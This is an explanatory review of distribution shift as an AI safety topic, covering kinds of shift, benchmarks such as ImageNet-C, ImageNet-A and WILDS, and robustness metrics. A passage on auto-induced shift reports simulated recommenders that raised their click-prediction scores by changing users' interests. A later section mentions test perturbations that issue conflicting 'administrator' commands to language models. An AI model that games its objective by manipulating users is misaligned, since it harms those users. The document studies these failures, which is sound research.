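# Robustness to distribution shift as AI safety research: aims, measurement, and the question of general capability

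## What distribution shift is and why safety researchers study it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning system and the data it processes later, in testing or in use. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the right answers in a large collection of examples. This does not guarantee correct answers on other kinds of cases, and accuracy on them is often lower. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, have worked on the problem since the mid-2010s, partly because a system that fails in this way can appear as confident as one that works.

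Tumour detection is a standard example of distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications. In one of them, the task is to tell whether a small square from a microscope slide of a lymph node contains breast cancer. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same dataset, reports that the training data are 302,436 squares from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. One test set has 33,560 other squares from the same 30 slides. These are in-distribution (ID) data, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data. Another test set has 85,054 squares from ten slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, so these are out-of-distribution (OOD).

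Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the standard way did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution on all ten datasets, including the tumour squares. A gap remained even with existing training methods designed to cope with shift. In the tumour test, the in-distribution score is a generous baseline because its squares come from slides that the model has partly seen. Some of the gap may therefore reflect new patients rather than the new hospital.

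Tissue slides look different from hospital to hospital, mainly because hospitals use different dyes and staining procedures. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten foundation models for pathology (large models that others adapt to particular tasks). They found that the hospital could be identified from the models' internal representations more accurately than the type of cancer could. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a sample with samples of a different class from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of 20 such models found that none was fully robust, and that correcting for stain and hospital did not remove the drop in performance.

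### Kinds of shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines shift in the usual way, as a difference between the joint distribution of the training data, P(x, y), and that of later data, Q(x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer. A joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(x)P(y|x) and as P(y)P(x|y), and the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

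| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) ≠ Q(x) | P(y\|x) = Q(y\|x) | A classifier that learned chairs and bicycles from photographs meets paintings of them |
| Label shift | P(y) ≠ Q(y) | P(x\|y) = Q(x\|y) | An illness becomes ten times as common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) ≠ Q(y\|x) | Possibly P(x) | A reader loses interest in a topic and stops clicking on the same articles |

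The tumour classifier's problem is closest to covariate shift. A new stain changes how the squares look, but not whether the tissue in them is cancerous. Both test sets are half tumour, which rules out label shift.

Under pure covariate shift, the right answer to any given input never changes, so a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly everywhere would still predict as well as possible on the new data. Real models learn it well only where training data are plentiful. A classical fix is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that examples resembling the new data count for more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that the variance of the weighted estimate becomes very large, or even infinite, unless P and Q are close. If a stain never occurs in the training slides, P(x) is near zero for slides that have it, and weighting cannot supply the missing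 examples.

Label shift and concept shift overlap. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. If half the patients are ill, a positive result means illness nine times in ten, but if one patient in a hundred is ill, it means illness about one time in twelve. The illness and the test are the same in both places, but P(y|x), the probability of illness given the test result, differs. Writers usually reserve "concept shift" for cases where the link between input and answer itself changes, as with the reader's tastes.

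These cases are difficult to tell apart in practice. Checking whether P(y|x) has held requires correct answers from the new setting, which an operator usually lacks after deployment. Amodei and colleagues therefore call the covariate shift assumption both very strong and untestable. They worry more that it is untestable, because a repair based on a false assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

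A distribution can also shift without anything new appearing. Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalization, where the test data come from sources absent in training (such as a new hospital), from subpopulation shift, where the sources are the same and only their proportions differ. They trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from a mixture of regions. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. An average over the training mixture would hide that difference, but someone who used the classifier only in Africa would get the 32.8% accuracy. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the line between domain generalization and subpopulation shift is blurred, since a source may be present in training but very rare.

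### When a system causes its own shift

A system can also change Q itself, because its outputs can affect the data it later receives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied such systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A crash predictor trained in summer will meet snowy roads in winter whatever it predicts, so that shift is external. But the articles a news recommender shows can change what a reader wants, which is concept shift, and can drive some readers away, which is covariate shift in the user base. If developers score the recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score either by predicting better or by recommending articles that make the remaining users easier to predict.

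Sometimes a system is meant to cause a distribution shift. A collision alarm that works prevents the crashes it warns of, which makes its predictions wrong. Shifts that a system causes can also do harm. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which asthma patients seemed to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on predictions from this dataset and treated asthma patients less aggressively would shift the data and endanger those patients.

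Their main experiment used a simulated news service. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and the more the top article appealed to them, the more often they came back. The researchers trained a small neural network as the recommender, first with ordinary training and then with population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With 20 copies and a replacement every ten steps, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

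Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders above about 60% accuracy; below that level, it caused less. Because Krueger and colleagues built the environment so that some shift was bound to happen, the experiment does not measure what real news services do. It isolates the effect of the training method. The stated goal stayed the same, and selecting among copies was enough to favour recommenders that benefited from changing their users. One remedy, moving learners between copies of an environment so that none could benefit from its own influence, worked in simpler tests but failed in this one.

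This case is a problem for any definition of robustness as accuracy that holds up when data change, because the simulated recommender's accuracy held up very well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, gives each environment a hidden measure of what the designer wants. It treats a failure as a robustness problem where that measure agrees with the reward the agent receives, and as a specification problem where the two differ. It lists distributional shift under robustness. Krueger and colleagues put the recommender's behaviour under specification, because click accuracy was never quite what the designer wanted. A usable definition of robustness to shift therefore has to be about how well a system keeps working *as intended*, and accuracy is a stand-in for that.

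### Shift and adversarial attack

Distribution shift and adversarial attacks both present a system with inputs unlike its training data, and researchers often discuss both under the word "robustness". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) separates them by where the difficult input comes from. Under distribution shift, a car's vision system may encounter a stop sign that is half hidden by a branch, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants drivers to ignore it. Nobody arranged these scenes to defeat the system, whereas an attacker arranges the scene deliberately, searching for an input on which the system fails.

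Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift and to adversarial attack differently. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Under shift, they usually measure the average of L(x, y) over data from Q. Under the most studied kind of attack, they measure the average of the *maximum* of L(x + d, y) over all small changes d that the attacker may make. A model can do well on the first measure and terribly on the second. One failing input in a million barely affects average accuracy at a new hospital, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. The defences also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that limiting how often outsiders can query a system might make some attacks impractical, but such a limit wouldn't help a car drive in snow.

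ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, falls between distribution shift and adversarial attack. The photographs are natural and unaltered, which suggests shift. But adversarial filtering selected them by keeping only images that existing classifiers got wrong, which suggests attack. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) groups ImageNet-A with adversarial tests in its analysis, but also cites the paper that introduced it as the example of work on distribution shift. Both descriptions are defensible. The images are hard to classify partly because of how they were selected.

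### How shift joined the safety agenda

Safety researchers study distribution shift because they want AI systems to cause fewer accidents, never fail unnoticed, and behave well in situations that nobody can test in advance. The two agenda papers that did most to define the problem for the field differ in how much emphasis they give each aim.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real AI systems. It argues that a productive discussion doesn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, and starts instead from practical problems with current methods. It attributes some accidents to a designer writing down the wrong objective, and others to a right objective that takes too many resources to check often. Distribution shift belongs to a third group, in which the objective is right but the system has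 learned from too little data or badly chosen data. The paper's running example is a fictional cleaning robot, which might use harsh chemicals in an office after they worked on a factory floor, or meet an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap.

They asked that a system often perform well on Q and that it recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A system may be able to do the second without the first. Even when the new data look nothing like the old and accurate prediction is hopeless, it may be able to report correctly that its error is probably high.

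Much of their concern was with the second part. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcripts. A diagnostic system may give a wrong answer with such high confidence that nobody passes the case to a doctor. An automatic safety check that relies on a trained model, such as one that checks whether a route is clear, may also fail without warning under the shift it should catch. Amodei and colleagues described most machine learning systems as carrying an implicit contract under which they need only perform well if training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rare in practice. They proposed a comparatively modest experiment, which was to train a leading speech system on a standard dataset so that it gives well-calibrated confidence on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcripts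 are not always good. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues split the problem between two of their four headings, putting the ability to withstand unusual events under "robustness" and the ability to detect them under "monitoring". The other two headings were alignment, the pursuit of hard-to-specify human values, and external safety, which covers risks in how people handle AI systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the agendas and finds the later one wider in scope because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

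"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also moved the emphasis towards rare and extreme events. Its leading example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and to one another, wiping out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. The paper argues that matching human robustness would not be enough, because people also handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly. It calls for tests with severe shifts, including some that are hard for people, and for simulated environments in which sudden shocks change everything that follows or a system's outputs alter its surroundings. It also calls for research on "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that successfully books a flight to the wrong city. These errors are related to what later work calls goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains skilled in a new situation but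 pursues an unintended goal.

The 2021 agenda's treatment of robustness is in tension with its criteria for choosing problems. Hendrycks and colleagues said they would focus on problems where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety, or which were likely to become harder within the decade. To show that robustness qualified, they noted that models trained on internet data and on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare road situations. But they also observed that the performance of many systems depends largely on data and parameter count, and one of their proposed remedies was to give systems more experience of unusual situations. If the solution is more data of the right kind, ordinary progress in AI might provide much of it.

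### Bottom-up repair and top-down theory

Ren and colleagues turned that suspicion into a general criticism. They describe two ways people have chosen AI safety research topics. In the top-down way, which they identify with alignment theory, researchers start with large risks from future systems and work backwards, mostly by argument and intuition, to technical problems they can study now. The paper's example is aligning language models with human preferences. In the bottom-up way, researchers start with systematic flaws in present systems and try to repair them. The paper's example of this is robustness to distribution shift.

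The label fits the tumour classifier perfectly but the agendas less well, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) bases its argument on an imaginary robot and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) on future environments larger and more connected than today's. Still, engineers can observe and measure this flaw in a working system, and they can see why it matters without a theory of superintelligence.

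Ren and colleagues object that both approaches may lead researchers to problems that are not distinct enough from general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. They are harsher on alignment theory, which they call "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research", though they allow that speculation about risks can help to identify possible failures in advance. Bottom-up repair may also waste effort, because a flaw in today's models may disappear in the next, larger generation even if nobody works on it. They urge researchers to work on flaws that will remain. Instead of either approach, they propose measuring how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability across many models. The criticism came from inside the field, since Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 agenda, contributed the idea for the 2024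 paper.

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" in their title for the presentation of capability gains as safety gains. Robustness to distribution shift is an obvious candidate. A tumour classifier that works at every hospital will harm fewer patients, but it is also a better classifier, which its maker already had strong commercial reasons to build. Ren and colleagues record, without endorsing it, the argument that poor robustness had kept driverless cars off most roads, so greater robustness would just be greater capability. That argument is harder to apply to a classifier that passes unfamiliar slides to a pathologist, because it may be safer to use even if it detects no more tumours than before. Safety researchers would like to find differential progress, an improvement in safety beyond what comes with a system's general improvement. The question is whether a model's better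 performance on out-of-distribution data is progress of this kind or only a gain in capability.

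## How robustness to shift is measured

Whether a model counts as robust depends on which unfamiliar data researchers test it on and how they combine its scores into a single figure. Researchers have developed most of their methods on image classifiers, mostly using ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into classes such as "banana" and "triceratops". The standard version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. Many trained ImageNet classifiers are publicly available, so anyone who builds a new test set with the same classes can test them all on it.

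### Test sets that vary ImageNet

The simplest way to create a shift is to corrupt existing test images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs for 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet test images under all 75 combinations. The experimenter knows what has changed, and the labels are still correct because the objects are the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because the test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur did not generalize to others.

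In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call such shifts synthetic because they are made by modifying existing images, and call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified. A classifier can be unusually good at classifying images with artificial fog added and still be no better than other classifiers on new photographs.

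ImageNetV2 is a natural test set whose makers tried to avoid any shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, for images uploaded in a similar period. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed the right object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the fraction who picked it is its selection frequency. For the main version, Recht and colleagues chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images. Classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images.

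They also built two versions from images that more of the workers had picked:

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions came from the same pool of photographs, and Recht and colleagues checked the labels by hand. The 14-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 classifier that began the modern period) and networks of similar accuracy. The shift in ImageNetV2 is therefore largely a change in difficulty, and its size is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports that Engstrom and colleagues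 later found statistical biases in how the set was built, and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points after correcting for them.

*ObjectNet* varies how objects are placed. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs people share online mostly show things in their usual positions and surroundings, which gives classifiers cues they can exploit. They paid 5,982 workers to photograph objects at home. For each photograph, a phone app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 ways to turn the object and one of three camera angles. The workers sent in 95,824 photographs, of which 50,000 passed the checks. ObjectNet has 313 classes, and 113 of them are also in ImageNet. On those 113, classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

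Some of that drop came from other objects in the photographs rather than from odd angles. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) noted that an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph often shows several. Borji drew boxes around the named objects in 18,574 images and ran classifiers on only the boxed areas. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on full images run through the same code, and 10 to 15 points higher than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. But a large drop remained. Borji also judged many of the images hard for people, so a score well under 100% need not mean the classifier is at fault.

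ImageNet-R (R for renditions) changes the style of the picture. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 30,000 cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. These mostly keep an object's shape but lose its natural texture, on which classifiers rely heavily. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

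### The bend in ImageNet-A

How ImageNet-A was built matters more than how the others were, because it determines the pattern of the results. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs that users of Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sites had labelled. They showed ten crops of each photograph to two ResNet-50 classifiers and discarded the photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each particular confusion, such as a lynx taken for a Persian cat, at most 15 times. Finally, they picked out clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier test, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand. The whole set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and Hendrycks and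 colleagues put human accuracy on it at about 90%.

A plot of many classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes bends sharply at ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the same as guessing among 200 classes. For stronger classifiers, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

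The filtering explains both parts of the curve. The first part is flat because weaker classifiers mostly recognise easy images, which the filter removed. To see why the other part is steep, suppose ResNet-50 gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and a newer classifier gets the same 900 right and ten more. The newer one gains one percentage point on the full set, but ten points on the 100 photographs that ResNet-50 missed. If Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered with a different classifier, the bend would presumably have come somewhere else.

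A very low score on ImageNet-A thus partly reflects the particular errors of ResNet-50, and a fast rise in scores afterwards need not mean that robustness has improved fast. Taori and colleagues describe the same pattern in language. Swag is a test of common sense built by adversarial filtering. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

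### Test sets from real uses

The ten datasets in WILDS are based on tasks that people already want models to do. Besides the tumour images from different hospitals, they include 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which animals trigger by moving past. The model has to identify the species from 182 options, and the test photographs come from traps not used in training. Camera angle, lighting, vegetation and the mix of animals differ from trap to trap. In the satellite dataset, the model sorts images into 62 kinds of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards, separately for five regions of the world, so the shift is partly in time and partly in place.

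These shifts are more realistic than artificial fog, but Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They list others where a real shift caused no appreciable drop, including one on recognising objects from cars in new locations and one on judging the sentiment of reviews of new kinds of product. Because of this selection, WILDS can show how bad shifts get but not how often a shift in ordinary use does any damage.

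### Raw accuracy, the gap and the worst group

Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on an ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on a shifted one. The simplest measure of robustness is acc₂, which is also the closest to what users in the new setting will experience. But acc₂ may rise only because a model has become better at everything, and it may be low because the new cases are hard for any model.

Many researchers therefore report the gap, acc₁ − acc₂. For the tumour squares, Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on the familiar hospitals and 70.3% on the new one, a gap of 22.9 points. The gap does not show how much of the fall in accuracy is due to the shift. In another of their datasets, a model must find the heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training fields in Europe and test fields in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, its heads are harder to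 pick out, and even a model trained on those fields would do worse there.

One way to measure robustness to shift is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. One model trains on the original data alone, and another on a mixture that includes some data from the new setting. On the same wheat images, the first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so about 14 points of accuracy depended on having seen similar fields. This method requires plenty of labelled data from the new setting, which developers usually lack.

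A bad model can also have a small gap. Someone who labels the tumour squares by tossing a coin will score 50% at every hospital and have no gap. A less extreme example is a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Its gap between ordinary images and renditions was 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for a standard ResNet-50, but its error rate was higher on both ordinary images (25.1% compared with 7.9%) and renditions (68.6% compared with 63.9%).

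Average accuracy can hide poor results on some groups, such as the satellite classifier's lower accuracy in Africa, so researchers report worst-group accuracy. This is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and a group might be a region, a hospital or a set of people. One WILDS dataset asks a model to spot toxic online comments. The standard model labelled 92.2% of comments correctly on average. Koh and colleagues also measured its accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mentioned each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. On the worst of these groups, it labelled 56.0% correctly.

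Worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the groups beforehand, and it is unreliable when the groups are tiny, since the lowest of thousands of scores is often due to bad luck. For a dataset of product reviews by thousands of people, Koh and colleagues instead used the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which was 53.8%, against an average of 71.9%. The worst group may also score low simply because it has the hardest cases. Koh and colleagues could check this for the satellite images. Mixing newer images into the training data raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, so much of that region's low score came from the shift.

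### Corruption error

ImageNet-C raises a further problem, which is how to combine 15 corruptions of unequal difficulty. Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so in a plain average of error rates the hardest corruptions would count for most. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet. Write E(f, s, c) for the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

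CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The average of the 15 values is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%.

That looks like progress in robustness, but ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. The relative corruption error takes this out by subtracting each classifier's clean error first:

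Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

As an invented example, suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61% at every severity. The corruption error is 61/80, or 76%. The relative version compares the increases in error, and is 37.1/36.5, or 102%, because ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in their real results: from AlexNet to ResNet, mCE fell a good deal, while relative robustness barely changed or got slightly worse.

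Relative corruption error is a form of the gap and has the same weakness, since a classifier that does poorly on clean images has less accuracy to lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich made another test, ImageNet-P, that does not use correct answers. It applies a series of tiny changes to an image, such as sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would get a perfect score, so this measure also needs to be read alongside accuracy.

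### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues accounted for the influence of ordinary accuracy when measuring robustness. The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift tends to shrink as classifiers improve, even if nobody has tried to make them robust. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet lost 12.5 points, while a much more accurate network from 2018 lost 10.7. Judging whether a new training method improves robustness therefore requires knowing how accurate an ordinary model with the same ordinary accuracy would be under shift.

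They took 78 standard classifiers, trained on ImageNet without any special measures, and fitted a curve β that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. Effective robustness is the distance above or below that curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The fit is a straight line when both accuracies are on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. This scale stretches the ends of the range, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.

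Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for such a measure with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift, and model B scores 90% and 76%. They give no baseline for the example, so this report assumes one, logit(β) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6, which divides the odds of a right answer by about 1.82. Model A's odds on the ordinary test are 4 to 1, so its baseline is about 2.2 to 1, or 68.7%. Model B's odds are 9 to 1, so its baseline is about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2%.

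| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, acc₁ | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy under shift, acc₂ | 75% | 76% |
| Gap | 5 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy under shift that the baseline predicts, β(acc₁) | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +6.3 points | −7.2 points |

B is slightly more accurate under shift, but A has a much smaller gap and much higher effective robustness (ρ). ρ also has a lower ceiling for B, because the baseline already predicts a high score for it. If neither model lost any accuracy under shift, ρ would be 11.3 points for A but only 6.8 for B. Comparing ρ between models of very different accuracy can therefore be misleading.

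A hospital choosing between these models should pick B. If its slides resemble the training data, B is right ten more times in every hundred. If they resemble the shifted test set, B is right about one more time in every hundred, a difference barely detectable with 10,000 test images. Model A would be the better choice if the hospital's slides differed even more from the training data and A's smaller loss of accuracy carried over to them, but results on one shift are weak evidence for that. The hospital would do best to test both models on its own slides, since the tumour classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line* with 95% accuracy in distribution ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the unseen hospital. It would also want to count missed tumours and false alarms separately, which these accuracy figures combine.

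Effective robustness is more useful to someone developing training methods. Whatever kept A's loss so small might do the same for a model as accurate as B. But it might also have made A worse overall, and ρ cannot rule that out. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some treatment with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

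Suppose A began as a standard model that scored 85% on the ordinary test and 75.7% under shift, as the invented baseline predicts. The treatment has raised ρ from zero to +6.3 points, but τ is −0.7, so users in the new setting are slightly worse off. If A had begun at 82% and 71.4% instead, τ would be +3.6 and the treatment would have been worthwhile.

A positive ρ can occur alongside a negative τ. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people, counting a run as correct only if the classifier got every frame right. On one of these datasets, classifiers trained against adversarial attacks had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models trained this way had an average τ of −8.5 points. They conclude that a useful intervention should make both figures positive.

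All of this depends on a trustworthy baseline β. A single line does not fit the results on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues used two, which meet at ResNet-50. On the tumour squares, models that are equally accurate on the ordinary test set vary so widely in accuracy at the new hospital that a baseline would mean little. The value of ρ also depends on which ordinary test set is used to measure acc₁, which is a serious concern for models trained on data from many sources.

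### What counts as out of distribution for a web-trained model

The ImageNet test sets were designed for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Cartoons are out of distribution for these classifiers because ImageNet's makers excluded them, but not for a model trained on a large part of the internet, where cartoons are common. Hendrycks and colleagues met this problem when they tested a classifier pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. It did better on ImageNet-R, but they did not count this as evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar styles, because Instagram has plenty of renditions.

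Sometimes the training data contain the test images. Barbu and colleagues mention that ImageNet turned out to overlap with a popular dataset of bird photographs, which cast doubt on some published results. They put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that anyone can search for marked copies in other datasets. They also forbade training on the images for any purpose. Testers must remove the border before using the images. The border does not address the millions of similar photographs that a web-trained model may have seen.

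For such models, the training distribution P is too large and varied to describe, and outsiders usually cannot inspect it. Researchers can still compute acc₁, acc₂ and ρ, since these require only two test sets and a group of models for comparison. But the result then describes a difference between two test sets, and the second may be at least as familiar to the model as the first. This is not a problem for someone who wants a classifier for cartoons, because a model that has seen many cartoons will work as intended on them. But anyone who wants to know how the model will handle something new can no longer learn this from a high score on ImageNet-R.

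### Tests for language models

Language models make the difficulty worse because it is hard to think of a kind of text that is certainly missing from their training data. Recent tests mostly avoid this problem by changing a question in a controlled way and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should not. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 school arithmetic problems into 4,473 variants. Some reword the problem, add spelling mistakes or alter the layout. Others add irrelevant sentences, pad the text or append instructions that conflict with the task. None of these changes affects the right answer. A final group makes the problem unanswerable, for example by omitting a necessary number or relying on an impossible premise, and the model should point this out.

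Each kind of change except the last comes in five strengths. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest strength at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original problems. The four models in the study, which date from 2024 and 2025, had different collapse points. For example, GPT-4o mini failed on added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. All four collapsed under conflicting instructions, and all did badly on impossible premises, typically calculating an answer instead of objecting. The conflicting instructions are closer to an attack than to a shift, since some are presented as commands from an administrator.

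The collapse point has the same fault as the gap because it is relative to each model's starting accuracy. A model that starts at 95% counts as collapsed when it falls below 76%, while one that starts at 50% can drop to 41% without counting as collapsed. Golsefid also reports accuracy, and readers need both measures.

Other researchers create new versions of the task. GSM-Symbolic (2024), which supplied Golsefid's 100 problems, generates new arithmetic problems from templates, and MATH-Perturb (2025) makes both simple and hard changes to competition problems. A model may do worse on the new versions because they are unfamiliar, or because it saw the original problems and their answers during training. Golsefid cites work that attributes part of such drops to memorisation. In such cases, memorisation inflates acc₁, so the gap overstates the effect of the change.

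Questions written after a model's training data were collected remove one of these doubts, because the model cannot have memorised them. Similarly, the satellite classifier in WILDS cannot have seen images from 2016 if its training data stopped at 2013. But new questions may be harder or easier than old ones, as the wheat fields were, and the remedy of training a second model on data from the new period is usually too expensive here.

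## How far ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Effective robustness means little unless ordinary accuracy is a good predictor of accuracy under shift. For many image classifiers built up to 2021, the prediction was nearly perfect. If a classifier's accuracy at a new hospital depended only on its accuracy at the old ones, robustness would not be separate from capability. Ordinary improvements to the classifier would also make it more robust, and safety researchers would have little to add. Later work found shifts for which the prediction fails, including some where more accurate models do worse under shift.

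### A straight line for many image classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, about 100 times more than earlier comparisons. Their baseline was a line fitted to standard classifiers, which ranged from AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet family of 2019. The line accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy under shift on ImageNetV2 (R² = 1.00 after rounding), 95% on ObjectNet, and 83% on a set of video frames whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. They also trained classifiers on random samples of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the images. These classifiers were less accurate but had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

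Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among classifiers outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Few of these classifiers had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. But Taori and colleagues also found that, although robustness to brightness changes and blur was among the better predictors, classifiers trained on those changes gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

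A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found similar lines well beyond ImageNet. They trained many of the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
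| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Images from 2016 onwards, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Camera-trap photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from other traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap photographs only | Photographs from other traps | 0.536 | 63 |

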